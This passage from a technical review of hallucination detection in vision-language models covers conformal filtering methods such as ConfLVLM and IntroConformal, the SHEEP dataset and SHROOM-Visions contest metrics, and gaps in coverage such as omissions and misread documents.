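If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag every answer with at least a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

### Why a more accurate model produces worse flags

The first example of a detector's mistakes assumed a sensitivity of 80 percent, a specificity of 90 percent and a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The table compares that model with one that is wrong 2 percent of the time. Each model gives 1,000 answers.

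| | 10% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct answers flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Precision | 47% | 14% |
| Wrong answers among those not flagged | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 4 of 886 (0.5%) |

For a base rate π, the formula is

precision = sensitivity × π ÷ (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) concludes that a detector's precision depends on the set of items it runs on, while its sensitivity and specificity can stay the same on another set.

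AUROC, *OpenHalDet*'s main measure, does not show this difference. It compares hallucinated answers with correct ones regardless of how many there are of each, so it could be identical for both models. But a system that withholds every flagged answer loses about one correct answer for each error it stops with the first model, and about six with the second. Few people would accept that ratio for a model that is already right 98 percent of the time.

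The flags could still help a reviewer, who would find 16 of the 20 errors by checking 114 answers instead of 1,000. For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the detector would have to flag only 1.6 percent of correct answers instead of 10 percent.

Real detectors have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on finding invented citations. If 2 percent of citations were invented, only 4 percent of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. Base rates also vary widely between tasks. For small text models, *HalluScan* (2026) found error rates of 2.5 percent on multiple-choice commonsense questions and 93 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to mislead models. A threshold that works for one task may therefore work poorly for another.

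### Calibrated scores

The cost rule above requires a real probability. A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers with that score are wrong, so that about 30 percent of answers scored 0.3 are hallucinated. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean score and the actual error rate across groups of answers with similar scores, weighted by group size. If 100 answers score 0.2 on average but 30 are wrong, and another 100 score 0.8 on average and 80 are wrong, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the calibration error is 0.05.

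A developer can correct the scores by using labelled examples to fit a curve that maps each score to an observed error rate. If the curve preserves the order of the scores, AUROC stays the same. The correction depends on the base rate. In the example above, a flag means a 47 percent chance of error for the first model but 14 percent for the second, so a curve fitted to the first model would greatly overstate the risk for the second.

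A well-calibrated detector may still be unable to separate right answers from wrong ones, like the earlier detector that scored every claim 0.05.

### Answering fewer questions

In selective answering, a system responds only when its confidence is high enough. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model reported its confidence in each answer, and the system withheld answers whose confidence fell below a threshold.

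| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 removed 52 wrong answers and 53 right ones, or about one right answer for each wrong one. Raising it further to 0.92 removed another 17 wrong answers and 122 right ones, or about seven right answers for each wrong one. That left 52 answers, one of them wrong, which is too small a sample to estimate the error rate precisely.

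Ortiz then reduced the number of video frames from 15–18 to six. Median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model does not recognize when it has too little evidence. But its overall error rate rose only from 23.6 to 27.4 percent, so a large drop in confidence would not have been justified. At the 0.71 threshold, the error rate stayed at about 9 percent, while the share of questions answered fell to 53.7 percent.

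AUROC summarizes how a score performs across all answers, but the number of questions a system can answer safely depends on its most confident answers. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) looked for thresholds that would keep errors among accepted answers below 20 percent on medical image questions. On one dataset, a probe and a simple entropy score had almost the same AUROC (0.627 and 0.625), but the system could accept 2.1 percent of answers with the probe and 7.1 percent with entropy.

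They also tested the obvious method, choosing the most permissive threshold that meets the target on labelled examples. On new questions, thresholds chosen this way exceeded the 20 percent limit in 409 of 778 cases. The most permissive threshold is often one that met the target on the labelled examples by chance. Thresholds chosen with a statistical safety margin exceeded the limit in only 1 of 210 cases.

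### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is one way to set such a margin. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) showed in *Conformal Risk Control* that it works with any model and any score, provided new cases resemble the labelled ones. Here a high score means the image seems to support a claim, the reverse of the suspicion scores above, so a higher threshold is stricter.

1. Collect n answers as a calibration set, split them into claims, and label each claim true or false.
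2. Score every claim with the detector.
3. Start with a low threshold and remove all claims that score below it. Give each answer a loss, such as 1 if any false claim remains and 0 otherwise.
4. Raise the threshold until the adjusted average loss is no higher than the target α.
5. For a new answer, keep only the claims that reach this threshold.

If R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set at threshold λ, and B is the largest possible loss, the condition in step 4 is

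(n ÷ (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term gives the new answer the worst possible loss, so the left side is at least as large as the average loss over all n + 1 answers, including the new one. If the calibration answers and the new answer come from the same source in no particular order, a condition called exchangeability, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is that average.

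The procedure chooses the threshold without knowing the new answer's loss, but the chosen threshold is never lower than the one that all n + 1 answers would have given. If raising the threshold never increases the loss, the expected loss still cannot exceed α.

Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and the target is 0.10. The largest possible loss is 1, so the adjusted error is (k + 1)/100, where k is the number of answers that still contain a false claim.

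| Threshold | Answers with a false claim left | Adjusted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.05 |

The procedure stops at a threshold of 0.8. If a new caption of the kitchen photograph contains claims about the apples (scored 0.95), the mug on the left (0.40) and the Egyptian pyramids (0.85), the system deletes the mug claim and keeps the other two. The caption still contains the false claim about the pyramids, but this does not violate the guarantee, which allows errors in up to 10 percent of such answers.

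With fewer than nine calibration answers, the second term alone would exceed 0.10, and the system would have to delete everything.

The guarantee depends on a loss that never rises as the threshold rises, but the share of false claims among those kept can rise. If an answer has a true claim scored 0.6 and a false one scored 0.9, the share is 50 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the basic procedure can then miss its target by a wide margin. One solution, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes, is to replace each loss with the highest value it reaches at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on how little the procedure's result changes when one example is added or removed.

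### ConfLVLM: filtering claims with an external model

*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies a closely related conformal method to image descriptions. In its system, ConfLVLM, a vision-language model describes an image and splits the description into claims. CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image, scores each claim. The system deletes claims that score at or below the threshold, and a language model merges the rest.

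The user sets how much error a response may contain and what share of responses may exceed that limit. A false object counts as three points and any other error as one. The main test required 90 percent of responses to contain no errors. It used 500 MSCOCO images, randomly split 50 times into 400 for calibration and 100 for testing.

ConfLVLM removed 95 percent of the false claims, which cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 responses with at least one error from 87.8 to 10.2 percent. The paper's abstract calls this the error rate of claims, but its detailed results show that it is the error rate of responses.

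ConfLVLM also removed most of the true claims. The paper's comparison with random deletion implies that about a third of LLaVA's claims were false. Of the claims ConfLVLM deleted, 34 percent were false, hardly more than with random deletion. Together, these figures mean that it removed roughly nine in ten claims. For GPT-4o mini, a more accurate model, only about 5 percent of the deleted claims were false.

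A looser tolerance preserves more text. In tests on chest X-ray reports, allowing up to three points of error instead of none reduced the share of empty reports by more than half.

### IntroConformal: using the model's own judgment

CLIP's scores were the weak point. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, published in September 2026, replace them with signals from the model that wrote the description. The better of their two signals comes from showing the model the image and a claim and asking whether the statement is true. The score is

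P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)),

where the probabilities are those the model gives to the two words as its next token. This takes one extra pass per claim, about as much work as scoring it with CLIP.

The table compares this score with ConfLVLM's CLIP score on MSCOCO descriptions. "Empty" is the share of responses that lost every claim, and "precision" is the share of deleted claims that were false.

| Model | AUROC, CLIP | AUROC, own judgment | Empty, CLIP | Empty, own judgment | Precision, CLIP | Precision, own judgment |
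|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 57% | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.52 | 0.76 | 65% | 23% | 25% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.52 | 0.72 | 51% | 13% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 42% | 0% | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 30% | 0% | 8% | 12% |

The model's own judgment ranked claims much better and left far fewer responses empty. Precision was still low, at 12 to 41 percent. With Qwen3-VL, almost nine in ten deleted claims were true.

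In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a pizza on a table in six claims, and the threshold was 0.940. The system correctly deleted a claim about a person in the background, which scored 0.385, but it also deleted a true claim about a wine glass, which scored 0.927. It kept only two of the six claims.

Some internal signals work less well. The researchers' other score, the similarity between hidden states in the last layers and those just before them, had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.58 on MSCOCO and left 43 to 73 percent of responses empty. On LLaVA's descriptions of particular kinds of bird, car and dog, even the model's own judgment left more responses empty than CLIP did (78 percent compared with 61 percent), although it had a higher AUROC.

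ConfLVLM limits how many responses contain any error, while IntroConformal limits the average share of false claims among the claims it keeps. Because that share can rise with the threshold, Atabuzzaman and colleagues use a different procedure, learn-then-test, which adds a margin to the error measured on the calibration set. For 400 responses, the margin is 0.054. They aimed for a limit of 10 percent, but after correcting for the many thresholds it tries, the procedure guarantees a limit of 17 percent, with 90 percent probability. The measured error for LLaVA-1.5 was 5.4 percent.

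For LLaVA, Phi and Llama, the error rates that *IntroConformal* lists for ConfLVLM match the share of responses with any error in the older ConfLVLM paper. Some of the reduction in empty responses could therefore come from a looser target. But for LLaVA-1.5, *IntroConformal* also compares the two methods on the stricter measure, the share of responses left with no false claims. IntroConformal reached 91 percent and ConfLVLM 90 percent, so the improvement seems real in at least this case.

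### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee is an average over similar data, so it can hide a much higher error rate on hard images, as a benchmark score can. Li and colleagues note that some uses require guarantees for particular groups, such as groups of patients, which their method does not provide. The method also does not give the probability that a particular answer is correct.

The guarantee also fails if live data differ from the calibration set. Khanmohammadi and colleagues list a new scanner, a different mix of patients and a change in how people phrase questions as reasons to label new examples and reset the threshold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested text models in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* and found that the guarantee did not hold when the data changed or when they added distracting material. Updating the model also requires a new threshold.

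A change to the detector also requires a new threshold. When Xu and colleagues added a second look at enlarged sections of the image but kept the old threshold, errors exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data. The second look can only raise a claim's score, so more false claims passed. With a new threshold based on the final scores, the system met the target. At a 10 percent error limit, it kept 34 percent of the claims in LLaVA-1.5's captions, compared with 24 percent without the second look. At 5 percent, neither version could keep any claims.

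Calibration examples must also be separate cases. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five models answer each question, and answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Treating them as independent let the system accept 26.9 percent of answers on one dataset instead of 6.0 percent, but the error rate was 20.9 percent, above the 20 percent limit.

Mistakes in the calibration labels also affect the threshold. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly reversed 5 percent of the labels, the threshold rose and the share of empty responses increased from 25 to 53.5 percent. These random mistakes made the system stricter, but labels that consistently mark a certain kind of false claim as true could make it too lenient.

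Finally, an empty answer counts as free of errors. A system that returned nothing for 90 percent of questions could meet a 5 percent limit even if half of its remaining answers contained a false claim. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar pattern in text models that look up documents. With a 5 percent limit, 95.8 to 97.2 percent of responses had no unsupported claim, depending on the model and dataset, but only 9.7 to 51.4 percent had any claims left.

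Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of responses that are not empty and the error rate among them. ConfLVLM's result for LLaVA-1.5 looks much weaker by this measure. If 57 percent of all responses were empty and 10.2 percent contained an error, the error rate among non-empty responses was about 24 percent. The same calculation gives about 12 percent for IntroConformal.

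## How detectors are tested and how far the tests can be trusted

The AUROCs, F1 scores and error rates reported for detectors are benchmark scores too. Researchers run a detector on a fixed set of labelled answers and summarise the results in one figure. Like a model's hallucination rate, that figure describes one mix of answers and cannot show whether a particular flag is right. A detector that catches 80 percent of hallucinated claims in a test might catch nearly all invented objects but hardly any errors about where objects are.

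Test labels are also harder to produce for span detectors than for POPE, where someone only has to record whether an object, such as a chair, is in the picture. People labeling spans have to decide which words of a free-form answer are wrong, and they often disagree. The SHEEP dataset and the SHROOM-Visions contest based on it, both from 2026, show how much this disagreement affects the results.

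### The SHEEP dataset

Mickus and colleagues built SHEEP from photographs and questions that tend to cause mistakes. Some questions assume things that do not match the picture, and some photographs show oddities such as three-legged cats. The 20,000 answers are split equally among English, French, Italian and Chinese.

| Source | Answers per language | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,300 | Random draw from the answers of five open models |
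| Preselected | 2,300 | Answers by the same models, chosen with the help of Gemma 3 so that rare types of error appear more often |
| Human-written | 400 | Answers by people imitating a model and making one deliberate type of error |

The five models are Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, and InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT, MiniCPM-V 4.5 and Qwen3-VL with eight billion each. The human-written answers are meant to keep the dataset useful after these models become obsolete. The 1,600 human-written items come from only 400 originals. Writers produced 100 in each of the four languages, and the researchers machine-translated each one into the other three and corrected the results.

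Mickus and colleagues used ten vision-language models as judges to check whether these items can stand in for real model errors. The judges' F1 scores on human-written answers correlated with their scores on each model's answers at 0.71 to 0.92. Their scores on two different models' answers correlated about as closely.

Each language had 12 annotators (11 for French), mostly university students, and three of them marked each answer. Each annotator worked through about 1,250 answers in a month. They had to mark the fewest characters that someone would need to change, and give each span one of five labels: invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting or other. Calling the red apples in the kitchen photograph green would be a mischaracterization, because the apples are there but the color is wrong.

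SHEEP treats claims that nobody can verify from the image as errors. Annotators may use clues in the picture, so they should accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but mark as an error the claim that an ordinary tropical beach is in Thailand.

The rule that hedges stay unmarked is less clear, because the instructions exempt only the hedging words and tell annotators to check the claim that follows. If a response says "it looks like there is a banana in the bowl" and the image shows no banana, an annotator who follows the instructions closely would mark "a banana", while one who remembers only that hedging is acceptable would mark nothing.

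### How the contest scores a detector

SHROOM-Visions drew 27 teams and 623 submissions, according to Vázquez and colleagues, who organized it. Teams could train on about 15,200 labelled answers. For the test, the organizers used another 4,898 answers, including all the human-written ones, and kept their labels secret.

For every character c in an answer, r(c) is the share of annotators who marked it, which is normally 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The system supplies its own probability p(c). The organizers compute three scores for each answer and average them over the test set. The first is the overlap,

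overlap = |R ∩ P| ÷ |R ∪ P|,

where R contains every character that at least one annotator marked, and P contains every character to which the system gave a probability above zero.

The second is Spearman's rank correlation,

correlation = ρ(r, p).

It ranks the characters by r and by p and measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. Only the order of the probabilities affects the result.

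The third score computes this correlation separately for each type of error and takes the average:

labelled correlation = (1 ÷ |L|) × Σ ρ(r_ℓ, p_ℓ).

L is the set of error types that either the annotators or the system assigned in that answer. If a system marks exactly the right word but labels it an invention instead of a mischaracterization, its correlation is 1 and its labelled correlation is 0.

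The best systems averaged 0.58 for correlation, 0.46 for labelled correlation and 0.51 for overlap across the four languages. To illustrate an overlap of about that size, suppose a model describes the three red apples in the kitchen photograph as "Seven green apples and a banana lie in the bowl." The annotators mark "Seven", "green" and "a banana", a total of 18 characters. The detector marks "green apples" and "a banana". The two sets share 13 characters and together cover 25, so the overlap is 13 ÷ 25 = 0.52. The detector missed "Seven" and wrongly marked "apples", but it would still show a reader where most of the errors are.

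A detector that marked half of the answers perfectly and got the other half completely wrong would have nearly the same average, so an average of 0.51 does not mean that most answers look like this.

### The two leading systems

The vroom-vroom system ranked first in French, Italian and Chinese. It uses five vision-language judges, four fine-tuned on SHEEP and one given examples in its prompt. Each judge copies the answer and puts tags around the wrong words, with an error type and a confidence of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The system flags a character as wrong only if at least two judges marked it. The probability it assigns to that character is the sum of the judges' confidences divided by five, so a word that three judges mark with confidences of 1, 1 and 1/3 gets 0.47.

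The two-vote rule worked better than the alternatives. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports that on English answers held back from the training data, the overlap was 0.36 when one vote was enough, 0.39 when two were required and 0.38 when three were. The best single judge reached 0.37. On the contest's test set, requiring three votes instead of two lowered every score in every language.

TÜRKSAT, which came first in English, also started with a group of judges. The team used the group's combined judgments to train smaller Qwen-based detectors that give each token a probability. It then combined several of these detectors and set a separate threshold for each language.

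| Language | Correlation, vroom-vroom | Correlation, TÜRKSAT | Overlap, vroom-vroom | Overlap, TÜRKSAT | Overlap, marking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.448 | 0.486 | 0.155 |
| French | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.514 | 0.499 | 0.168 |
| Italian | 0.563 | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.163 |
| Chinese | 0.608 | 0.581 | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.256 |

The averages of 0.58 and 0.51 are calculated from the best result in each language, whichever system achieved it. On its own, vroom-vroom averaged 0.57 and 0.49.

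### Credit for marking nothing

The last column of the table gives the scores of a baseline that never marks anything. It scores above zero because some answers contain no annotated errors. When a system also marks nothing in such an answer, the overlap formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which the organizers count as 1.

Under the published rule, an answer scores 1 if either the system or the annotators marked nothing. In practice, both must have marked nothing, since the baseline's English score of 0.155 is exactly the share of answers that the annotators left unmarked. A system scores 0 on an answer if it marks nothing when there are errors, or marks even one word when there are none.

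A detector that finds no errors can therefore beat one that finds many. Suppose a test has ten answers, three of them without errors.

| | Detector A marks nothing | Detector B marks something in every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven answers with errors | 0 each | 0.4 each |
| Three answers without errors | 1 each | 0 each |
| Average overlap | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Marking nothing also scored higher than two real detectors in the contest. Annotators left 48 percent of the randomly selected Chinese answers unmarked, so marking nothing gave an overlap of 0.480 on them, compared with 0.460 for DSR and 0.458 for Scalar_Nitk.

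*Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing* (2026), which Srinivas Harish submitted to the contest, is entirely about this problem. Vázquez and colleagues list it as a discussion of how leaving answers unmarked affects the metrics.

Error-free answers account for a somewhat lower share of the overall score for Sckwoky, another entry. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* reports an overlap of 0.415 on 202 English answers used for tuning, but 0.326 on the answers with errors. About 21 percent of the answers had no errors, so these contributed roughly 0.16 of the 0.415, or 38 percent. On a separate set of 157 answers, error-free answers contributed 40 percent of the score.

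Sckwoky deserves some of this credit, because a useful detector has to leave correct answers unmarked. But a single average doesn't show separately how well a system does this and how well it marks hallucinations. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that future contests add a measure for unmarked answers. In their contest, the systems left 35 percent of answers unmarked, while the annotators left 19 percent unmarked.

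The annotators' figure is low partly because an answer counts as error-free only if no annotator marked anything. If even one annotator marks a single doubtful word, an empty prediction scores 0 instead of 1.

### How stable the rankings are

To estimate how much the rankings depend on the choice of test answers, Vázquez and colleagues drew 25,000 random samples from the test set and ranked the systems on each. In English, TÜRKSAT's average rank for labelled correlation was 2.9, with a 95 percent interval from first to tenth place. The second-placed system, vroom-vroom, beat TÜRKSAT in 45 percent of the samples.

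However, these intervals look too wide. The baseline that marks nothing scores 1 on 15.5 percent of the English answers and 0 on the rest. In samples of 1,201 answers, the size of the full test set, its score should fall between about 0.135 and 0.175 in 95 percent of cases. The published interval runs from 0.03 to 0.30, which is what samples of about 30 answers would give.

The rankings are therefore probably more stable than the intervals suggest. TÜRKSAT's lead of 0.008 over vroom-vroom is still too small to mean much. But the tenth-place system was 0.11 behind, and 1,201 answers should be enough to establish a difference of that size.

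The mix of answers also affects the order. The table shows labelled correlations for English, including those of L1cache, a detector that uses only the text and not the image.

| System | All answers | Human-written | Random | Preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | 0.434 | 0.488 | 0.407 | 0.406 |
| vroom-vroom | 0.425 | 0.536 | 0.374 | 0.366 |
| L1cache | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.377 | 0.265 |
| Marking nothing | 0.155 | 0.013 | 0.296 | 0.162 |

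On human-written answers, vroom-vroom came first and L1cache 21st. On randomly selected answers, L1cache came third, just ahead of vroom-vroom. Some of this reversal probably comes from unmarked answers, which make up 30 percent of the random set and only 1 percent of the human-written one. L1cache leaves a whole answer unmarked if the answer seems correct. Its overlap on the random answers was 0.314, hardly better than the 0.296 for marking nothing.

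L1cache is an extreme case, and the overall ranking of systems was more stable. The rankings on human-written and preselected answers correlated with each other at 0.86 to 0.97, depending on the language and metric. The rankings on random answers differed more from these two. When Chinese systems were scored by labelled correlation, the random-answer ranking correlated with the human-written one at only 0.58.

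Results on the random answers are the most relevant for checking a model's ordinary output, because nobody selected or wrote those answers to contain errors. The leading systems do worse on them. In English, vroom-vroom's unlabelled correlation was 0.68 on human-written answers and 0.44 on random ones. The writers' instructions may explain part of the difference, since they required each mistake to be discoverable from the image.

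A good score does not show that a detector uses the image, because a text-only system can do well on part of the test. The Sckwoky team tested this by giving their detector the wrong image for each answer. On the English tuning answers, the overlap fell from 0.422 to 0.183, which is lower than the 0.213 for marking no text as hallucinated. With no image, the overlap was 0.297. Their detector depends heavily on the image, though it also gets some information from the text.

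Results from small development sets are less reliable still. *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026) combined two models that had each reached an overlap of 0.51 on 50 English answers, but the combined system scored 0.32 in the contest. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, an average over 50 answers has a margin of error of about 0.11, so chance alone probably does not explain the drop. The test set also contained human-written answers and fewer answers without errors.

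### Noisy labels or real ambiguity

All of these scores treat the annotators' marks as correct, but the annotators often disagreed. The vroom-vroom team found that 80 to 86 percent of the marked characters, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators. Long spans count for more in this figure because they contain more characters. Athar and colleagues counted spans in the English training data instead and found that 71 percent were marked by only one person.

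Annotators also disagreed about whether an answer contained any error. For randomly selected answers, two annotators gave the same verdict about 70 percent of the time, an agreement of 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two annotators marked spans in the models' English answers, their marks overlapped by 0.35 on average. This is lower than TÜRKSAT's 0.486, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the contest compares a system's marks with the combined marks of three people.

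Some of the disagreement could come from slips that the annotators would acknowledge if corrected. Each annotator had more than a thousand answers to check, and a wrong detail in a long answer is easy to overlook. Agreement on whether an answer contained an error was also much lower in French (0.32) than in Chinese (0.50), although the questions were translations of the same originals. Differences between the groups of annotators and between the answers may each explain part of this gap.

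Other disagreements reflect different views of what counts as a hallucination. In vroom-vroom, some annotators marked locations that the model had inferred correctly but that were hard to verify from the picture, and some marked accurate details that followed a mistaken identification. The same annotators agreed more often on human-written answers (0.57), which suggests that they could apply the rules more consistently when the errors were clear.

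A single case can be hard to classify. In the earlier black sheep example, one annotator marked the entire answer, even though the instructions advise against marking whole sentences unless necessary. The annotator may have been careless, or may have reasonably judged that everything said about a nonexistent sheep is false.

The number of judges that flag a passage gives some indication of how many people will object to it. On average, 0.11 of the three annotators marked a character that none of vroom-vroom's five judges had flagged, compared with 2.07 for a character that all five had flagged. The team takes this as evidence that disagreement between models reflects disagreement between people, but the same pattern would appear if some errors were easier to see than others. Based on the same figures, about 45 percent of the annotators' marks fell on text that no judge had flagged.

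Whether the disagreement is noise or ambiguity affects the best score a detector could achieve. Suppose an answer contains five phrases of equal length that someone might mark. One is a clear error, and all three annotators mark it. Each annotator also has an independent 20 percent chance of marking each of the other four phrases. The chance that at least one of them marks a given doubtful phrase is then

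1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

A detector that marks only the clear error would have an average overlap of about 0.40. One that marks all five phrases would average 0.59, and no detector could do better without information about what these three people would mark.

If the doubtful phrases are correct and were marked by mistake, the detector that scores 0.40 has made no errors. Careful relabelling would raise its score to 1, while the score of the detector that marks everything would fall to 0.20. In that case the contest's results understate how good cautious detectors are, and improving the labels should take priority over improving the detectors. HalluWord took a step in this direction by having people review the words on which two labelling models disagreed.

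If the doubtful phrases are ambiguous, relabelling would not remove the disagreement, because a fifth of careful readers would still object to each one. Adding annotators would not fix the overlap score either. With 20 annotators, almost every doubtful phrase would be marked by at least one of them, so a detector that marked everything would score close to 1. The correlation scores use a better target, the share of people who object to each phrase. More annotators would make this share more precise, so a detector that gave the clear error a 1 and the doubtful phrases 0.2 could approach a perfect correlation.

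SHEEP probably contains both kinds of disagreement, and three annotators per answer are too few to separate them. An overlap of 0.51 therefore does not mean about half of what is achievable. A detector that estimates what share of readers would object to a phrase would at least let users decide how to treat doubtful phrases. A hospital might flag every phrase that at least one in five readers would question, while a general chatbot's operator might flag only those that most readers would reject.

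## Which errors, media and models are covered

A detector's coverage is the kinds of error, media and models on which it works. SHEEP contains only answers about photographs, and its annotators ignored anything an answer left out. A detector that does well on SHEEP may still fail on a scanned invoice, a video or an answer from a commercial model.

### From objects to facts

In the OmniHallu tests, Yang and colleagues found that invented objects were the easiest errors to detect, followed by wrong attributes, misdescribed events and wrong relations. Checking whether an image contains a banana means finding one object, which object detectors do directly. Checking the claim "the mug is to the left of the bowl" requires finding two objects and comparing their positions.

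Object labels are also the easiest to obtain, since public photo collections already include them, but relying on them keeps the tests narrow. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (October 2026) still looks for MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object. It skips words such as "table" and "seat", which often refer to something else, as well as most dog breeds and jobs such as "chef".

Factuality errors have the least coverage. To catch one, a detector must identify what the image shows and then compare the claim with outside knowledge, and a mistake in the first step can make the second unreliable. If a caption calls the Louvre pyramid Egyptian and the verifier makes the same mistake, a web search about Egyptian pyramids will support the caption. Web searches help even less with specialized images. In an example from the survey by Chen and colleagues, a model describes lungs affected by COVID-19 as healthy. No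 web page describes that particular X-ray, so both the detector and the people who label its test data need medical expertise.

Few tests measure factuality errors separately, and OmniHallu has no category for them. These errors are also rare in ZINA's data, so a detector could miss all of them with little effect on its score. HALP did much worse on questions about knowledge than on questions about attributes.

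### Omissions

A caption of the kitchen photograph may leave out the mug and still be right in every word. Span detectors and claim checkers miss this kind of error because they only check what the caption says. Methods that use internal signals, such as attention maps, have a similar limit. *PatchGate* (2026) points out that they mainly affect object words the model is already likely to produce, so they can suppress a false "banana" but do little to recover a missing "mug".

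Finding an omission requires a list of what the answer should mention. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a judge that receives one object label at a time and checks whether the caption mentions that object. The researchers warn against counting its "no" verdicts as hallucinations, because long captions mention more of the listed objects and so would seem to contain fewer hallucinations.

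An object detector can supply such a list for a new image, and *PatchGate* proposes an inventory based on the model's own internal evidence. Comparing repeated answers could also help. If nine of ten sampled captions mention the mug, its absence from the tenth may be worth reporting, but this method would miss an object that most captions leave out. Which omissions matter depends on the request, so a list alone can't determine it. Leaving out the mug is fine in a one-line caption but not in an answer to "What on this table could spill?"

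An omission can also look like a correct answer. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on pictures of objects from which an essential part had been removed. Asked to list every part they could see, the models left out the removed part for 51 to 80 percent of the edited images, depending on the model, and listed it for the other 20 to 49 percent. But they also left out 10 to 14 percent of the parts that were visible in the original pictures, so some of the apparently correct lists were probably oversights. Subtracting these reduces the range of 51 to 80 percent to 40 to 67 percent.

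### Misread documents

A model may fill in characters it can't read in a damaged document. *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces DocHallu, which pairs 2,671 original document images with damaged versions. Every model tested reported information as if it had read it when the damage had removed or obscured the evidence. This happened more often with numbers than with text. Context can often restore a missing letter in a word, but rarely a missing digit in an invoice total.

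The researchers also swapped internal activations between runs to find where the errors began. They linked the errors strongly to the vision encoder, although the decoder could then amplify them.

Finally, they used a language model to filter the finished answers. This reduced exposure to hallucinations by 36 percent on average and by up to 88 percent. These figures don't measure how many correct readings the filter also removed.

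A conventional text-recognition system could provide a second check. Lee, Mohta and colleagues, in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, deliberately introduced errors into text and tested seven models on 1,706 documents. The vision-language models often corrected or rewrote the text, while conventional systems, which read character by character, got only about 1 percent worse. A disagreement between the two kinds of system over an invoice total is a good reason to flag the number. The comparison will help less on pages that neither can read. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that models' reliance on context can become a liability on badly degraded pages. Benchmarks made up mostly of clean modern documents may hide this problem.

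### Answers about missing or wrong images

A model may describe an image it never received, for example because an upload failed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without attaching any. The models confidently described visual details in more than 60 percent of cases on average. Adding instructions of a kind common in benchmark tests raised this to between 90 and 100 percent for most models. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal findings.

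An application can easily check whether an image has arrived, and it can detect a black one from simple pixel statistics. A real image that doesn't belong to the question, such as another patient's X-ray, is harder to detect. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 19,004 question-image pairs. About a quarter had the right image, and the rest had a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, or a black image.

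The researchers' own method uses CLIP, the image–text model that ConfLVLM uses to score claims. It finds the ten image patches most similar to the question at each layer of CLIP's image encoder. If the image is relevant, this similarity should grow in the later layers. The full system also checks the pixels and queries the vision-language model on whether the image fits the question.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
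|---|---|---|
| Full system by Miah and colleagues | CLIP, pixels, the model's own verdict | 0.92 |
| Probe in the style of HALP | Hidden states | 0.90 |
| Similarity of image and question | SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP | 0.87 |
| The model's own verdict | One extra prompt | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 generated answers | 0.61 |
| Agreement across rephrased questions | Four generated answers | 0.55 |

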